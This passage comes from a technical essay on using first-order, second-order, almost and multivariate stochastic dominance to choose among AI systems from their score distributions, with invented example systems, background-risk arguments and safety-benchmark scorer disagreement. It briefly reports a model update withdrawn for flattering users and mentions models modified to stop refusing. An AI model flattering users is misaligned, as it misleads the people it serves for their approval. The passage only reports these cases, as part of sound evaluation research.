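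Almost dominance also leaves out some ordinary people. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, so if the scale starts at 0, the class excludes a mildly risk-averse person with square-root utility at every ε, even though that person prefers C. Leshno and Levy wanted to support the common advice that long-term investors should hold more shares, and the square root and similar functions are the ones for which the length of the investment makes no difference. They admit that whether such a function counts as extreme "is rather subjective". The verdict is not guaranteed to hold for people outside the class, but they may well agree with it.

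### Repairs to the second-order version

Leshno and Levy's second-order rule requires −u″, which measures how sharply a risk-averse person's utility function bends, to be at most 1/ε − 1 times its lowest value at every score. If any stretch of the function is straight, that lowest value is zero, so −u″ must be zero everywhere and the whole function must be a straight line. The rule therefore excludes the catastrophe-averse person, whose function consists of two straight pieces, at every ε.

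The theorem that went with this class was wrong, though the first-order theorem stands. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample. Prospect P pays 2 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼. Prospect Q pays 1 with probability ¼ and 3 with probability ¾. The violation ratio under the 2002 definition is 0.2, so the theorem implies that everyone whose −u″ varies by a factor of at most 4 should prefer P. But consider a person whose −u″ is 1 below 2.5, 4 between 2.5 and 4, and 1 above that. This person is in the class but prefers Q, with an expected utility of 22.47 for Q and 22.28 for P if u(0) = 0.

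The 2002 definition measured the violation by adding up differences between the cumulative distribution functions, but it should have used differences in mean shortfall, because those are what bending puts weight on. The corrected ratio is the total amount by which X's mean shortfall exceeds Y's, over all targets, divided by the whole area between the two shortfall curves. X's mean must also be at least as high as Y's. The ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.375 for P against Q, and from 0.013 to 0.017 for C against A. C therefore wins for every risk-averse person whose −u″ varies by a factor of at most 58, rather than the 74 implied by the faulty theorem.

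*A note on almost stochastic dominance* (2013) points out that the new definition restores the link to expected utility but no longer preserves the hierarchy of orders, as the old one did. For example, with ε set at 0.015, C almost dominates A at first order but not at second order, even though second-order dominance is supposed to be easier to achieve. This is because ε limits the utility function's slope in the first-order rule and its curvature in the second-order rule, so the second class of functions is not a subset of the first. A chooser therefore can't carry a tolerance over from one order to the other.

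The second-order class may also fail to exclude the right utility functions. The function u(x) = 16x − x² has a constant second derivative, so it belongs to the class at every ε, yet its absolute risk aversion is 1/(8 − x), which grows without limit as the score approaches 8. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* makes this criticism in general terms and proposes a further condition that excludes extremely risk-averse functions. The first-order rule seems better for choosing among AI systems anyway, because people don't have opinions about the second derivative of their utility function, whereas a hospital or a regulator could at least try to say how many times worse it is to lose a point at the bottom than at the top.

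### When the worst outcome is a catastrophe

Leshno and Levy justify leaving people out with an example close to C and A. One prospect pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays one dollar for certain. They expect everyone to take the gamble and call a utility function that favours the dollar "extreme", but they do not claim that nobody has such preferences. Tzeng and colleagues later use the stronger word "pathological", and *Multivariate Almost Stochastic Dominance* adds that such functions are unlikely to represent many decision makers, or perhaps any.

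Their example is convincing because the area against the gamble is only 0.01, while the area in its favour is about 990,000. A person would refuse the gamble only if they valued some part of the first dollar about 99 million times as much as some later dollar. For C against A the factor is only 74, so one can dismiss the first preference as too unusual to matter and still take the second seriously.

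Whether 74 is a lot depends on what a score of 0 stands for. If it stands for a useless answer, 74 is generous. Hardly anyone thinks that getting a useless answer instead of a mediocre one is 74 times as bad as getting a mediocre answer instead of an excellent one. If a 0 stands for the death of the user, 74 is far too low. More generally, if C fails with probability q, the factor is 0.75/q − 1:

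| C's failure rate | C wins if marginal utility varies by at most a factor of | C wins if absolute risk aversion is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,499 | 2.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 749,999 | 3.28 |

At a rate of one death in 10,000 uses, the class excludes everyone who thinks that one death outweighs 7,499 users getting an excellent answer instead of a mediocre one. Most stakeholders surely hold that view, so calling it pathological would be a mistake. The rule would leave out their considered opinion, and the agreement it relies on would be only among the remaining stakeholders.

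One argument for limiting the class is that, without a limit, C fails to dominate even at one death in a billion, and most people's behaviour is inconsistent with a penalty that large. For example, they drive to restaurants when they could eat at home. Their aversion to death is enormous but finite, so some factor would cover them. This argument shows that a limit exists but does little to locate it. It also concerns risks that people take for themselves, and they may reasonably want a company to be stricter about the risks it imposes on others.

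Leshno and Levy say that ε is "determined subjectively" and suggest an experiment to find it. The experimenter offers people a gamble with a slight violation, raises its top prize until 95% of them choose it, and calculates ε at that point. This would be a sensible way to learn about money, but a chooser can't learn anything about deaths from an ε measured with cash lotteries. Borrowing one from the finance literature for a medical chatbot would therefore be a mistake.

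It is safer not to fix ε in advance. *Almost Dominance* (2023) defines a coefficient for each pair of distributions that gives every ε at which almost dominance holds. A chooser can calculate this coefficient, convert it to a factor, and ask whether any stakeholder might reasonably exceed that factor. For C and A, the chooser would ask whether anyone affected could consider a point lost near the bottom more than 74 times as bad as a point lost near the top. If a score of 0 can mean a death, someone could, so the chooser can't rely on dominance to decide between C and A.

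### Whether stakeholders are risk-averse at all

People who like risk, at least sometimes, cause trouble at the other end of the class. Many people buy insurance and also gamble, as *Further properties of fractional stochastic dominance* notes, and a concave utility function cannot easily explain both. Most subjects in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths. Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, note that targets and aspiration levels can lead a mostly cautious person to seek some risks.

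Some uses of AI are like this. A mathematician who wants a proof has little use for one that is half right, so their utility is almost flat over most of the scale and rises steeply near the top. Someone who generates twenty designs and keeps the best one benefits from variety and loses little from the failures. Both would choose B (2 or 8 with equal chance) over A, and they wouldn't be making a mistake.

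People classed as risk-averse in an experiment don't always make risk-averse choices. Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, gave subjects ten choices, each between two lotteries with equal means, one of which dominated the other at second order. Among the risk-averse subjects, 76% chose the dominant lottery at least seven times, as did 96% of the very risk-averse. Bruner's model treats the departures as errors that become rarer as risk aversion increases. That is plausible, but it must then be difficult to tell from a person's choices whether they are mildly risk-averse or not risk-averse at all.

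The disease experiment is weaker evidence for risk-seeking than it looks, since most people chose the safe option when the question was worded in terms of lives saved. If a chooser added risk-seeking functions to the class because of such answers, the choice of system would depend on how a questionnaire was worded. The mathematician, by contrast, prefers risk because of what the outcomes are worth to the user. So risk aversion is a reasonable assumption when the worst outcomes are harms, but a poor one when they are failures the user can discard without loss.

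A chooser who cannot assume risk aversion can still use first-order dominance. Between first and second order there are also intermediate rules, which economists call fractional orders. Each admits all risk-averse people plus some who like risk to a limited degree:

- Müller and colleagues require that a point higher on the scale is never worth more than 1/γ times a point lower down, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 this is second-order dominance, and at γ = 0 it is first-order dominance.
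- Huang, Tzeng and Zhao (2020) put a lower limit of −(1/c − 1) on absolute risk aversion, with c between 0 and 1.
- Xie, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion*, put a lower limit of −(1/ℓ − 1) on relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by the score. The person with utility x² has a relative risk aversion of −1 and belongs to the class when ℓ is ½ or less.
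- Lando, Arab and Oliveira (2020), in *Second-Order Stochastic Comparisons of Order Statistics*, describe a rule that draws k outcomes from each distribution, keeps the best, and compares the results at second order. This suits the designer who generates several versions.

A no longer dominates B under any of them, because the two have equal means and anyone with even a slight, consistent liking for risk prefers B. If the developers improve A by one point, so that it scores 5 or 7, it dominates B under Müller's rule as long as γ is at least ⅓. Even people who value a point at the high end three times as much as one at the low end then prefer the improved A. It also passes Xie and colleagues' test at ℓ = ½, which here compares average squared scores (37 against 34). In Lando and colleagues' comparison, it still dominates when users keep the better of two outputs, since both averages are then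 6.5 and the improved A varies less. When users keep the best of three, B has the higher average (7.25 against 6.75), so the improved A no longer dominates.

Many common utility functions satisfy the preference conditions for more than one of these rules, so those conditions alone don't settle which rule to use. *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws* (Mao, Wang and Zhao, 2026) suggests choosing by whether one option still dominates the other when the same independent random factor affects both. Only under Müller's rule is dominance always preserved both when the factor is added to the outcomes and when the outcomes are multiplied by it.

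None of these intermediate rules can rank C against A, because their classes all include every risk-averse person, even the most extreme. Almost first-order dominance can, and it does not assume risk aversion. Its class for C against A includes the person with utility x + x², whose marginal utility rises from 1 to 17 over the scale, and risk-averse people whose marginal utility falls by as much as a factor of 74. A chooser who is unsure whether the stakeholders like or dislike risk can still choose C if confident that none of them weighs one point on the scale more than 74 times as heavily as another.

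## Whether stakeholders must respect dominance, and what background risk changes

The argument for never choosing a dominated system has four premises:

1. The outcome distributions are right.
2. Only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter to a stakeholder comparing two systems.
3. Each stakeholder prefers the system with the higher expected utility.
4. Each stakeholder's utility function lies in the class.

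If all four premises hold, no stakeholder prefers a dominated system to the one that dominates it, so choosing the dominated system satisfies no stakeholder's preference. That last step is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the ex ante Pareto principle: choose one option over another if it is better for each person separately, taking uncertainty into account. Few people would dispute that step, but the premises are easier to challenge.

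### The premises about outcomes

The first premise can fail through bad luck in testing. System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0) has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tests without a failure. It would then appear to score 8 every time and to dominate System A (4 or 6 with equal chance) at first order. This seems to be a reason to test more or require a margin, not to pick a system that one believes to be dominated. For very rare harms, however, running enough tests may be impractical.

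The second premise leaves out who is harmed. Suppose two systems each score 0 in 1% of interactions and 8 in the rest, but one fails at random and the other fails only people who write in a minority dialect. Their outcome distributions are identical, but many stakeholders would still object to the second system. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) answers this kind of objection with two tickets on a coin toss. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails, so the second dominates the first. If someone cares which ticket they hold when they win nothing, that preference belongs in the value of the outcome, and the second ticket may no longer dominate.

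The same approach works for the dialect case, because an outcome can include facts about who was harmed and how. But then a dominance verdict based on the evaluators' scores gives no guidance to people who care about unfairness if those scores ignore it.

### The premises about preferences

Expected utility theory relies on the sure-thing principle. If you would choose X supposing that some event happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, and you can't influence the event, you should choose X. Some philosophers and economists reject this principle because it rules out caring about the overall spread of an option's outcomes. Their best-known alternatives are Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Both start from the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that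 well:

value = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂))·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(at least x₃))·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, x₂ the next worst, and so on. The function r rises from 0 to 1, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only 1/4. With u(x) = x, this person values A at 4.5, System B (2 or 8 with equal chance) at 3.5 and C at 7.84.

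Such people still respect first-order dominance, because if X is at least as likely as Y to reach each level, each weight is at least as large for X. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory that violates it. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, did allow violations, and a cumulative version replaced it in 1992 largely for that reason.

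Respecting second-order dominance requires more, but a concave u and a convex r, such as p², are enough. A convex r gives bad outcomes more than their share of the weight, so the formula becomes a weighted average of tail averages of utility, which are never lower for the dominating system. Without a convex r, a concave u isn't enough. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) lists the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published for the cumulative theory. Someone with these parameters has a concave utility function for gains but gives a 1% chance of the best outcome a weight of about 5.5%. They would value a 1% chance of scoring 8, with 0 otherwise, as highly as a sure 0.30. They would therefore choose this gamble over a sure 0.08, even though the sure score equals the gamble's average and so dominates it at second order.

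As for the fourth premise, people who like risk fall outside the second-order class, and a stakeholder can fall outside even the first-order class if the score measures the wrong thing. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, though many of them liked it. If the score had been user approval, anyone worried about flattery would have considered some higher scores worse. Widening the class to include such people doesn't help, because almost no system will dominate another once some people want higher scores and others want lower ones. The evaluators need a score for which everyone agrees that higher is better.

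With such a score and the right distributions, the case for avoiding first-order dominated systems is very strong. It requires only the assumption that people want a better chance of reaching each level, which is much weaker than the third premise.

### Dominance as a complete decision theory

Tarsney goes further and proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no alternative first-order dominates it. One attraction of this rule is that it can still rank some options when outcomes have infinite value. If a stakeholder thinks a 0 is infinitely bad, then C and a version of C that fails half as often both have an expected utility of minus infinity. Expected utility can't separate the two, but the second version dominates the first.

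Another attraction concerns tiny probabilities. Maximising expected value can require people to give up a large, certain good for a tiny chance of an astronomical one, and Tarsney wants a theory that lets them decline.

An obvious problem with the rule is that it seems to permit almost anything. It would allow A, B and C, and it would allow choosing a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving 1,000 for certain. Tarsney answers that people rarely care only about what their choice produces. They care about a total, such as their lifetime wealth or the amount of good in the world, and most of that total is uncertain for reasons unrelated to the choice. Once this background uncertainty is included, many more options dominate others.

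### How noise produces dominance

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) proved the general result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. If gambles X and Y have finite means and X has the higher mean, there is a random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. If X's mean is not higher, no such Z exists. Adding more independent noise to both sums never undoes the dominance.

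They also proved a second-order version. If two gambles have equal means and different finite variances, adding some independent noise to both makes the one with the lower variance dominate. For example, if a system scores 5 with probability 0.8, and 0 or 10 with probability 0.1 each, neither it nor B dominates the other without noise, but suitable noise makes it dominate B.

C has a mean of 7.92 and A has a mean of 5, so some noise makes C dominate A. To see why, compare the chances that each total is at most s. If f is the density of the noise, then

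P(A + Z ≤ s) − P(C + Z ≤ s) = ∫ [F_A(t) − F_C(t)]·f(s − t) dt

C dominates if this is never negative. The bracket is the same gap as in the test for almost dominance, with an area of 0.04 against C and 2.96 in its favour, a ratio of 74. If the noise were equally dense everywhere, the expression would be positive at every s. No probability distribution is that flat, but Tarsney proved that C + Z dominates if f always varies by less than a factor of 74 over any stretch of 8 points, the full range of outcomes.

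With background noise, C ranks above A for every stakeholder in the class, whereas almost dominance leaves some stakeholders out. The density of the noise plays the role that marginal utility plays in almost dominance.

The Laplace distribution is a convenient choice of noise. Its density is proportional to exp(−|x|/λ), so over 8 points it changes by at most a factor of exp(8/λ), which is below 74 if λ is above 1.86. A sharper argument shows that λ = 1 is enough, which is a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. This is the same argument that ranked C above A for everyone with absolute risk aversion of at most 1, with the rate at which the density rises replacing the rate at which marginal utility falls. Mu and colleagues use this parallel in their proof, which treats the cumulative distribution function of the noise as if it were a utility function.

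Here are the chances of a low total with λ = 2:

| Chance of a total at or below | A alone | C alone | A plus noise | C plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 1% | 12.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 1% | 34.2% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 87.4% | 50.5% |

Without noise, A is the safe choice for someone who dreads a total below 2. Adding noise means A no longer guarantees a total above 2, and C protects better because its usual 8 offsets most bad draws. The catastrophe-averse person from the earlier sections would switch to C.

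The noise needs heavy tails. If it had a lowest possible value, C plus noise could fall 4 points further than A plus noise ever could, and C would not dominate. Normally distributed noise fails too, because its tails are too thin. The person with utility −exp(−2x) prefers A to C, and independent normal noise doesn't change that, because it multiplies their expected utility by the same finite factor whichever system they choose. Laplace noise with λ = 2 makes the factor infinite, so both options have an expected utility of minus infinity and this person's utility function no longer favours A. Pomatto and colleagues show that the noise can be drawn from a normal distribution with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided that it is otherwise drawn from a distribution with heavy enough tails.

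A small gamble can become dominant with little background risk. Mu and colleagues calculate that taking an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 dominates declining it for anyone whose other wealth has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of $156 or more. For an investor with $100,000 in an index fund, the standard deviation over a single day is about $1,000. Yet in a survey of clients of an American bank, with median wealth above $10 million, 71% rejected a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Mu and colleagues take this as evidence of narrow framing, meaning that people judge each risk separately from the others they face. Stakeholders answering a questionnaire about a chatbot probably do the same, so those who say they prefer A may change their minds when reminded of the other risks they face.

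### Which stakeholders have background risk

A national health service that licenses a chatbot for patients might qualify. If it cares about the total health of the population, the chatbot is a small factor alongside epidemics and staff shortages, neither of which depends much on the choice of chatbot. Heavy tails are harder to establish. Tarsney argues that anyone unsure which of several distributions is correct should average them, and that the heaviest-tailed one then determines how likely extreme outcomes are. But a population is finite, which limits how bad the total can get. Tarsney's main example is instead the total value in the universe, whose size has no known upper limit. With bounded noise, C can come very close to dominating A, but it still does worse than A at the very worst totals.

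A regulator judged only on one product's failures has no background risk to add, so A and C remain incomparable. The same is true for anyone who thinks a company must not cause deaths, however well things go elsewhere. The result requires adding the system's effects and the background on a single scale, where a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another, and a death caused by bad medical advice may not belong on such a scale.

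Even when harms add up, someone has to judge how large they are. If C's failure counts as −K instead of 0, C has the higher mean only while K is below the break-even penalty of 292, and above that, background noise favours A. Background risk can therefore settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept, but not one about how bad the harm is. It also takes far more noise to favour C when the harm is severe. At K = 200, C still has the higher mean, but the standard deviation of Laplace noise has to be about 420 points, compared with 1.4 when failure counts as 0.

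Independence can also fail. If competing products share a base model with C, one flaw may make them all fail at once, making the background worst exactly when C fails. A system deployed widely enough may also change the background, for example by replacing the doctors who would have caught its mistakes.

Mu and colleagues show that if losses stop at a floor, as they do for a firm that can go bankrupt, the noise no longer needs heavy tails to produce dominance. The firm can ignore whatever happens below the floor. This should not reassure anyone else, because the people the firm has harmed bear the losses it fails to pay.

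Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on background noise. Zhao argues that when people think about a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. A deployed system handles a long series of requests. Over ten independent requests, A's lowest possible total is 40, and C falls below that only if it fails at least six times, with probability about 2 in 10 billion. Again, this helps only if stakeholders care about the total. For someone counting deaths, C still fails on average once in every hundred requests, however long the series.

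### What it means for caution, and why critics resist

If a stakeholder cares about a large and uncertain total, general risk aversion is a poor reason to prefer A to C, because choosing A does little to make the total safe. A better argument for A would need to show that C's failures are worse than the score reflects, that they coincide with other disasters, or that other gains cannot offset them.

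Gambles on rare, extreme outcomes are an exception, because they can have a clearly positive mean and still not dominate. Tarsney considers a gamble that causes one death with probability ½ and saves two lives with probability p. The background risk follows a Laplace distribution with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. The gamble has a positive mean if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. If the gamble might save 2,000 lives instead of two, its mean is positive once p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only once p is above about 0.003, more than ten times as high.

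Tarsney welcomes this gap because it lets people decline long shots. But it also weakens the case for avoiding unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a risky system almost always saves one more life than a safe one, but has a small probability of causing a catastrophe. Against the same background, the safe system cannot dominate if that probability is below about 0.3%, no matter how many people the catastrophe would kill, so Tarsney's theory would permit either system. This seems a serious defect for choosing among AI systems, because a selection rule ought to forbid risks like a 0.2% chance of an enormous disaster. More background uncertainty lowers the threshold, but never to zero.

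Most critics have a different complaint, which is that events nobody can affect should not bear on the choice at all. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, calls this principle Simple Separability, and shows that it combines badly with dominance. In a small version of Kosonen's example, a safe option saves one life. A risky option saves four lives with probability 0.28 and otherwise none. Meanwhile, an uncertain number of lives will be saved on a distant planet:

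| Probability | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky option | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both options can produce any total from 1 to 4, but the risky one is more likely to produce 4 and less likely to produce 1, so it dominates. The background needs no heavy tails here because it is linked to the gamble rather than independent of it. If the distant planet is irrelevant, the risky option must also be better when considered alone. The same construction works for a prize of 1,000 lives with a probability just above one in a thousand, and for ever larger prizes at ever smaller probabilities. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore take such long shots however small the probability, a position philosophers call fanaticism.

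Tarsney avoids fanaticism by giving up separability. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, would rather keep separability, and finds fanaticism highly plausible compared with letting a ranking depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney tries to make this dependence less strange with the case of Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random, heavy-tailed number of years, typically in the thousands. The 100 years are no longer guaranteed, and the gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total. The example is persuasive, but the box changes Methuselah's own life, whereas events in distant galaxies don't affect the life of a patient using a medical chatbot.

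Kosonen also discusses what happens when the uncertainty is resolved. It would be odd to choose the risky option while ignorant of the distant planet if one would refuse it whatever one then learned about the planet. This cannot happen to stakeholders who maximise a finite expected utility of the total, because if C is better on average over the possible backgrounds, it must be better for at least one of them. The catastrophe-averse person, for instance, would choose A on learning that the background was 0, and C on learning that it was 10, because even a failure would then leave the total well above 2. The problem does arise for the person with utility −exp(−2x), who would choose A after learning any background, although under Laplace noise with λ = 2, dominance requires them to choose C before they learn it.

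## Harm scores and several kinds of harm at once

Nearly every comparison so far has taken the outcome scores as given. When the outcomes are harms, the choice of scale can determine which system dominates, and a single score may combine several harms that people weigh differently.

### How the scale changes the verdict

Rescaling the scores without changing their order preserves first-order dominance but can undo or create second-order dominance. Squaring the scores undid System A's second-order dominance over System B. For an example of the opposite effect, suppose the evaluators change the score for a failure of System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0) from 0 to −1,000 and leave all other scores alone. C's mean falls from 7.92 to −2.08, and System A (4 or 6 with equal chance) now has at least as high a capped average at every cap. A therefore dominates C at second order, although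 the two were incomparable before and neither system's behaviour has changed. Any failure score of −292 or lower has the same effect.

The new score contains a claim about values, even though it looks like a technical choice. A risk-averse person values a point low on the scale at least as much as a point high on it. On the new scale, the drop from 4 to the worst outcome is 1,004 points and the drop from 8 to 4 is 4 points, so "risk-averse" now describes only people who think the bigger drop is at least 251 times as bad. Someone who thinks it is only 50 times as bad is no longer in the utility class, although nobody decided to exclude them.

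Toxicity scores have this problem. A toxicity classifier typically gives the probability that a reader would call a reply toxic. Suppose every reply from one chatbot gets 10%, while another chatbot's replies split evenly between 1% and 19%. Both average 10%, so the steady chatbot dominates at second order. But a tester could equally report the log-odds of a reply being harmless. The steady chatbot then scores 2.20 and the other averages 3.02, so the steady chatbot no longer dominates. Neither scale measures harm, because a reply that is almost certainly a little rude may do less damage than one with a 30% chance of being a credible threat.

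Severity grades from 1 to 5 have an order but no obvious distances between them. First-order dominance suits them well because the tester only has to check, for each grade, which system produces that grade or worse less often. Second-order dominance also assumes that each step up the scale is at least as bad as the step before it. That may well be true, but someone has to defend it. If the tester instead reduces the grades to "safe" and "unsafe", the system with fewer unsafe replies always dominates, because there are only two outcomes left. The choice of cut-off, rather than the dominance test, can then decide which system ranks higher.

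### When scorers disagree

First-order dominance does not help if two scorers rank the same replies differently. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They split each of five safety benchmarks, all of which draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, into its prompts and its scorer. A scorer is the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers.

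The scorers disagreed widely. On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. Across the experiment, changing the scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This held for only 8 of the 13 models, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

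Khan and Hadfield-Menell then ranked the models under each combination of prompts and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it labeled nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The ranks of the models in between varied much more, and one model tuned for finance ranged over nine places. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm, with an average correlation between their rankings of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

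Some of this movement may not affect dominance. If two scorers rank replies in the same order but set different thresholds for harm, testing for dominance on the grades before the thresholds are applied would avoid the problem. But if they disagree about which of two replies is worse, no relabelling of the grades can reconcile them, and a system can dominate under one scorer and be dominated under the other. The experiment changed judge, rubric and threshold together, so its results do not show how much of the disagreement is about thresholds and how much is about order. Some of it does seem to be about order. When a user asks how "I could" get someone's personal details by phone, some scorers look at the user's stated intent and others at how specific the answer is. A chooser who finds several scorers credible should at least check for dominance under each of them.

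### Two harms together or apart

Suppose a medical chatbot can leak private data or give dangerous advice, and nobody knows how the stakeholders weigh one against the other. The chooser assumes only that every stakeholder likes or is indifferent to a reduction in either harm.

System X dominates system Y at first order on several measures if one can pair X's outcomes with Y's, using up each system's probabilities exactly, so that X's outcome is at least as good on every measure in every pair. This pairing is called a coupling. If it exists, each stakeholder does at least as well with X in every pair, and therefore on average. If not, some non-decreasing utility function favours Y.

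Two more invented systems show why it isn't enough to look at each harm separately:

| Outcome | System J | System S |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 99% | 98% |
| Data leak only | 0% | 1% |
| Dangerous advice only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 1% | 0% |

Each system leaks data in 1% of interactions and gives dangerous advice in 1%, so they tie on any test that measures one harm at a time. But neither dominates the other. J does not dominate S because J's double failures are worse than anything S does, so they can't be paired with S interactions that are at least as harmful. S does not dominate J either, because half of S's failures would have to be paired with interactions in which J did no harm.

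Let a be the utility a stakeholder loses from a leak alone, b the loss from dangerous advice alone, and c the loss from both together. J costs this person 0.01c on average and S costs 0.01(a + b). That leaves three possibilities:

- If c = a + b, the person is indifferent. This is true of anyone whose utility is a sum of separate terms for the two harms.
- If c is larger than a + b, the person prefers S. The harms might compound, for instance if a patient made ill by bad advice also loses a job because of the leak.
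- If c is smaller than a + b, the person prefers J. Someone who simply counts harmed users is in this position, because J harms half as many.

For smooth utility functions, the corresponding test is the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y. It is positive if an improvement on one measure is worth more when the other measure is already good, and negative if the improvement is worth less. People who think that harms compound have a negative cross-derivative. Unless the chooser is sure that the utilities add up, evaluators need to record which harms occur in the same interaction, as well as how often each occurs.

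### Finding a coupling by optimal transport

One can look for a coupling by hand with four possible outcomes, but not with thousands of replies scored on nine metrics. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, treat the search as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to match two distributions that gives the smallest total penalty. Each matched pair adds a penalty for every metric on which X falls short of Y. If the smallest total is zero, X dominates. If not, they divide it by the smallest total possible when differences in both directions are penalized, which gives a violation ratio between 0 and 1. For J and S the ratio is 0.5 whichever one is tested for dominance.

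The ratio depends on the metrics' units, although dominance does not. Larger shortfalls raise the ratio more, so a metric that runs from 0 to 100 counts for far more than one that runs from 0 to 1. A low ratio may just mean that X does well on the metric with the largest numbers. Anyone who accepts a ratio above zero has therefore accepted some rate of exchange between the metrics, which the chooser was trying to avoid.

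Plain optimal transport also needs too much data. With d metrics, the estimation error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error with nine metrics takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many samples. The computation is heavy too, since 5,000 replies from each model make 25 million possible pairs. Rioux and colleagues address both problems by penalising matchings that are far from random pairing. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any number of metrics, and a fast algorithm can find the matching. They proved that the penalised cost approaches the original one as the penalty goes to zero.

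They also proved that, with enough samples, the estimated ratio is approximately normally distributed around the true one, and that resampling the data shows how widely it varies. A tester can then conclude that X almost dominates Y if the estimate is far enough below a chosen tolerance. To rank many models without choosing a tolerance, they average each model's ratios against all the others and test whether one model's average is lower than another's.

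A simulation with five measures created Y from X by moving each score up with probability p and down otherwise. The ratio changed linearly with p, as it should. The method was then applied to 12 language models whose answers had scores on nine automatic metrics, such as BLEU and BERTScore, which compare an answer with a reference text. Its ranking of the models was closer to one based on ChatGPT's judgements than were the rankings from two methods that first combine the metrics into one score.

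Rioux and colleagues suggest that their method did better because it captures how the metrics depend on one another, but their settings give some reason to doubt this. The cost in this experiment was log(1 + exp(0.2z)), where z is X's shortfall on a metric. This function is almost a straight line for shortfalls between −1 and 1. If it were exactly straight, every matching would have the same total cost, and only the average scores would matter. So if the metrics ran from 0 to 1, the method did little more than add up averages. ChatGPT is also just another automatic scorer, so agreement with it is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

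### Mixing ordinal and cardinal criteria

A tester can count needless refusals but can only rank grades of severity. Generalized stochastic dominance is meant to use both kinds of information. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues developed it for comparing classifiers in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2023). The chooser records which outcomes are at least as good as others and which improvements are at least as large as others. The utility class contains every function, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), that respects these judgements. If the chooser makes no judgements about the size of improvements, the method is essentially ordinary first-order dominance on several measures.

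A linear program can check whether X dominates Y. The unknowns are the utilities of the possible outcomes, the chooser's judgements are linear constraints on them, and the objective is to minimise X's advantage over Y. X dominates Y if this minimum is at least zero. J's advantage over S is 0.01 × (1 − v − w), where v and w are the utilities of the two outcomes with a single harm. Each can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the advantage ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 and neither system dominates.

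Treating a criterion as cardinal is a stronger assumption than it sounds. In Jansen and colleagues' construction, equal improvements on the cardinal criteria must add equal utility. The possible scores of A and C are 0, 4, 6 and 8. Going from 0 to 4 must add as much utility as going from 4 to 8, and going from 4 to 6 as much as going from 6 to 8, so the utilities must be 0, ½, ¾ and 1. The class then contains only one person, who is risk-neutral, and C dominates A. Similarly, J and S tie because a second harm must reduce utility by the same amount whether or not the first has happened. Treating the criteria as cardinal therefore excludes everybody who worries especially about rare disasters or combinations of harms. The general framework doesn't require this assumption. A chooser could enter only a judgement they are confident about, such as that falling from 4 to 0 is at least as bad as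 falling from 8 to 4.

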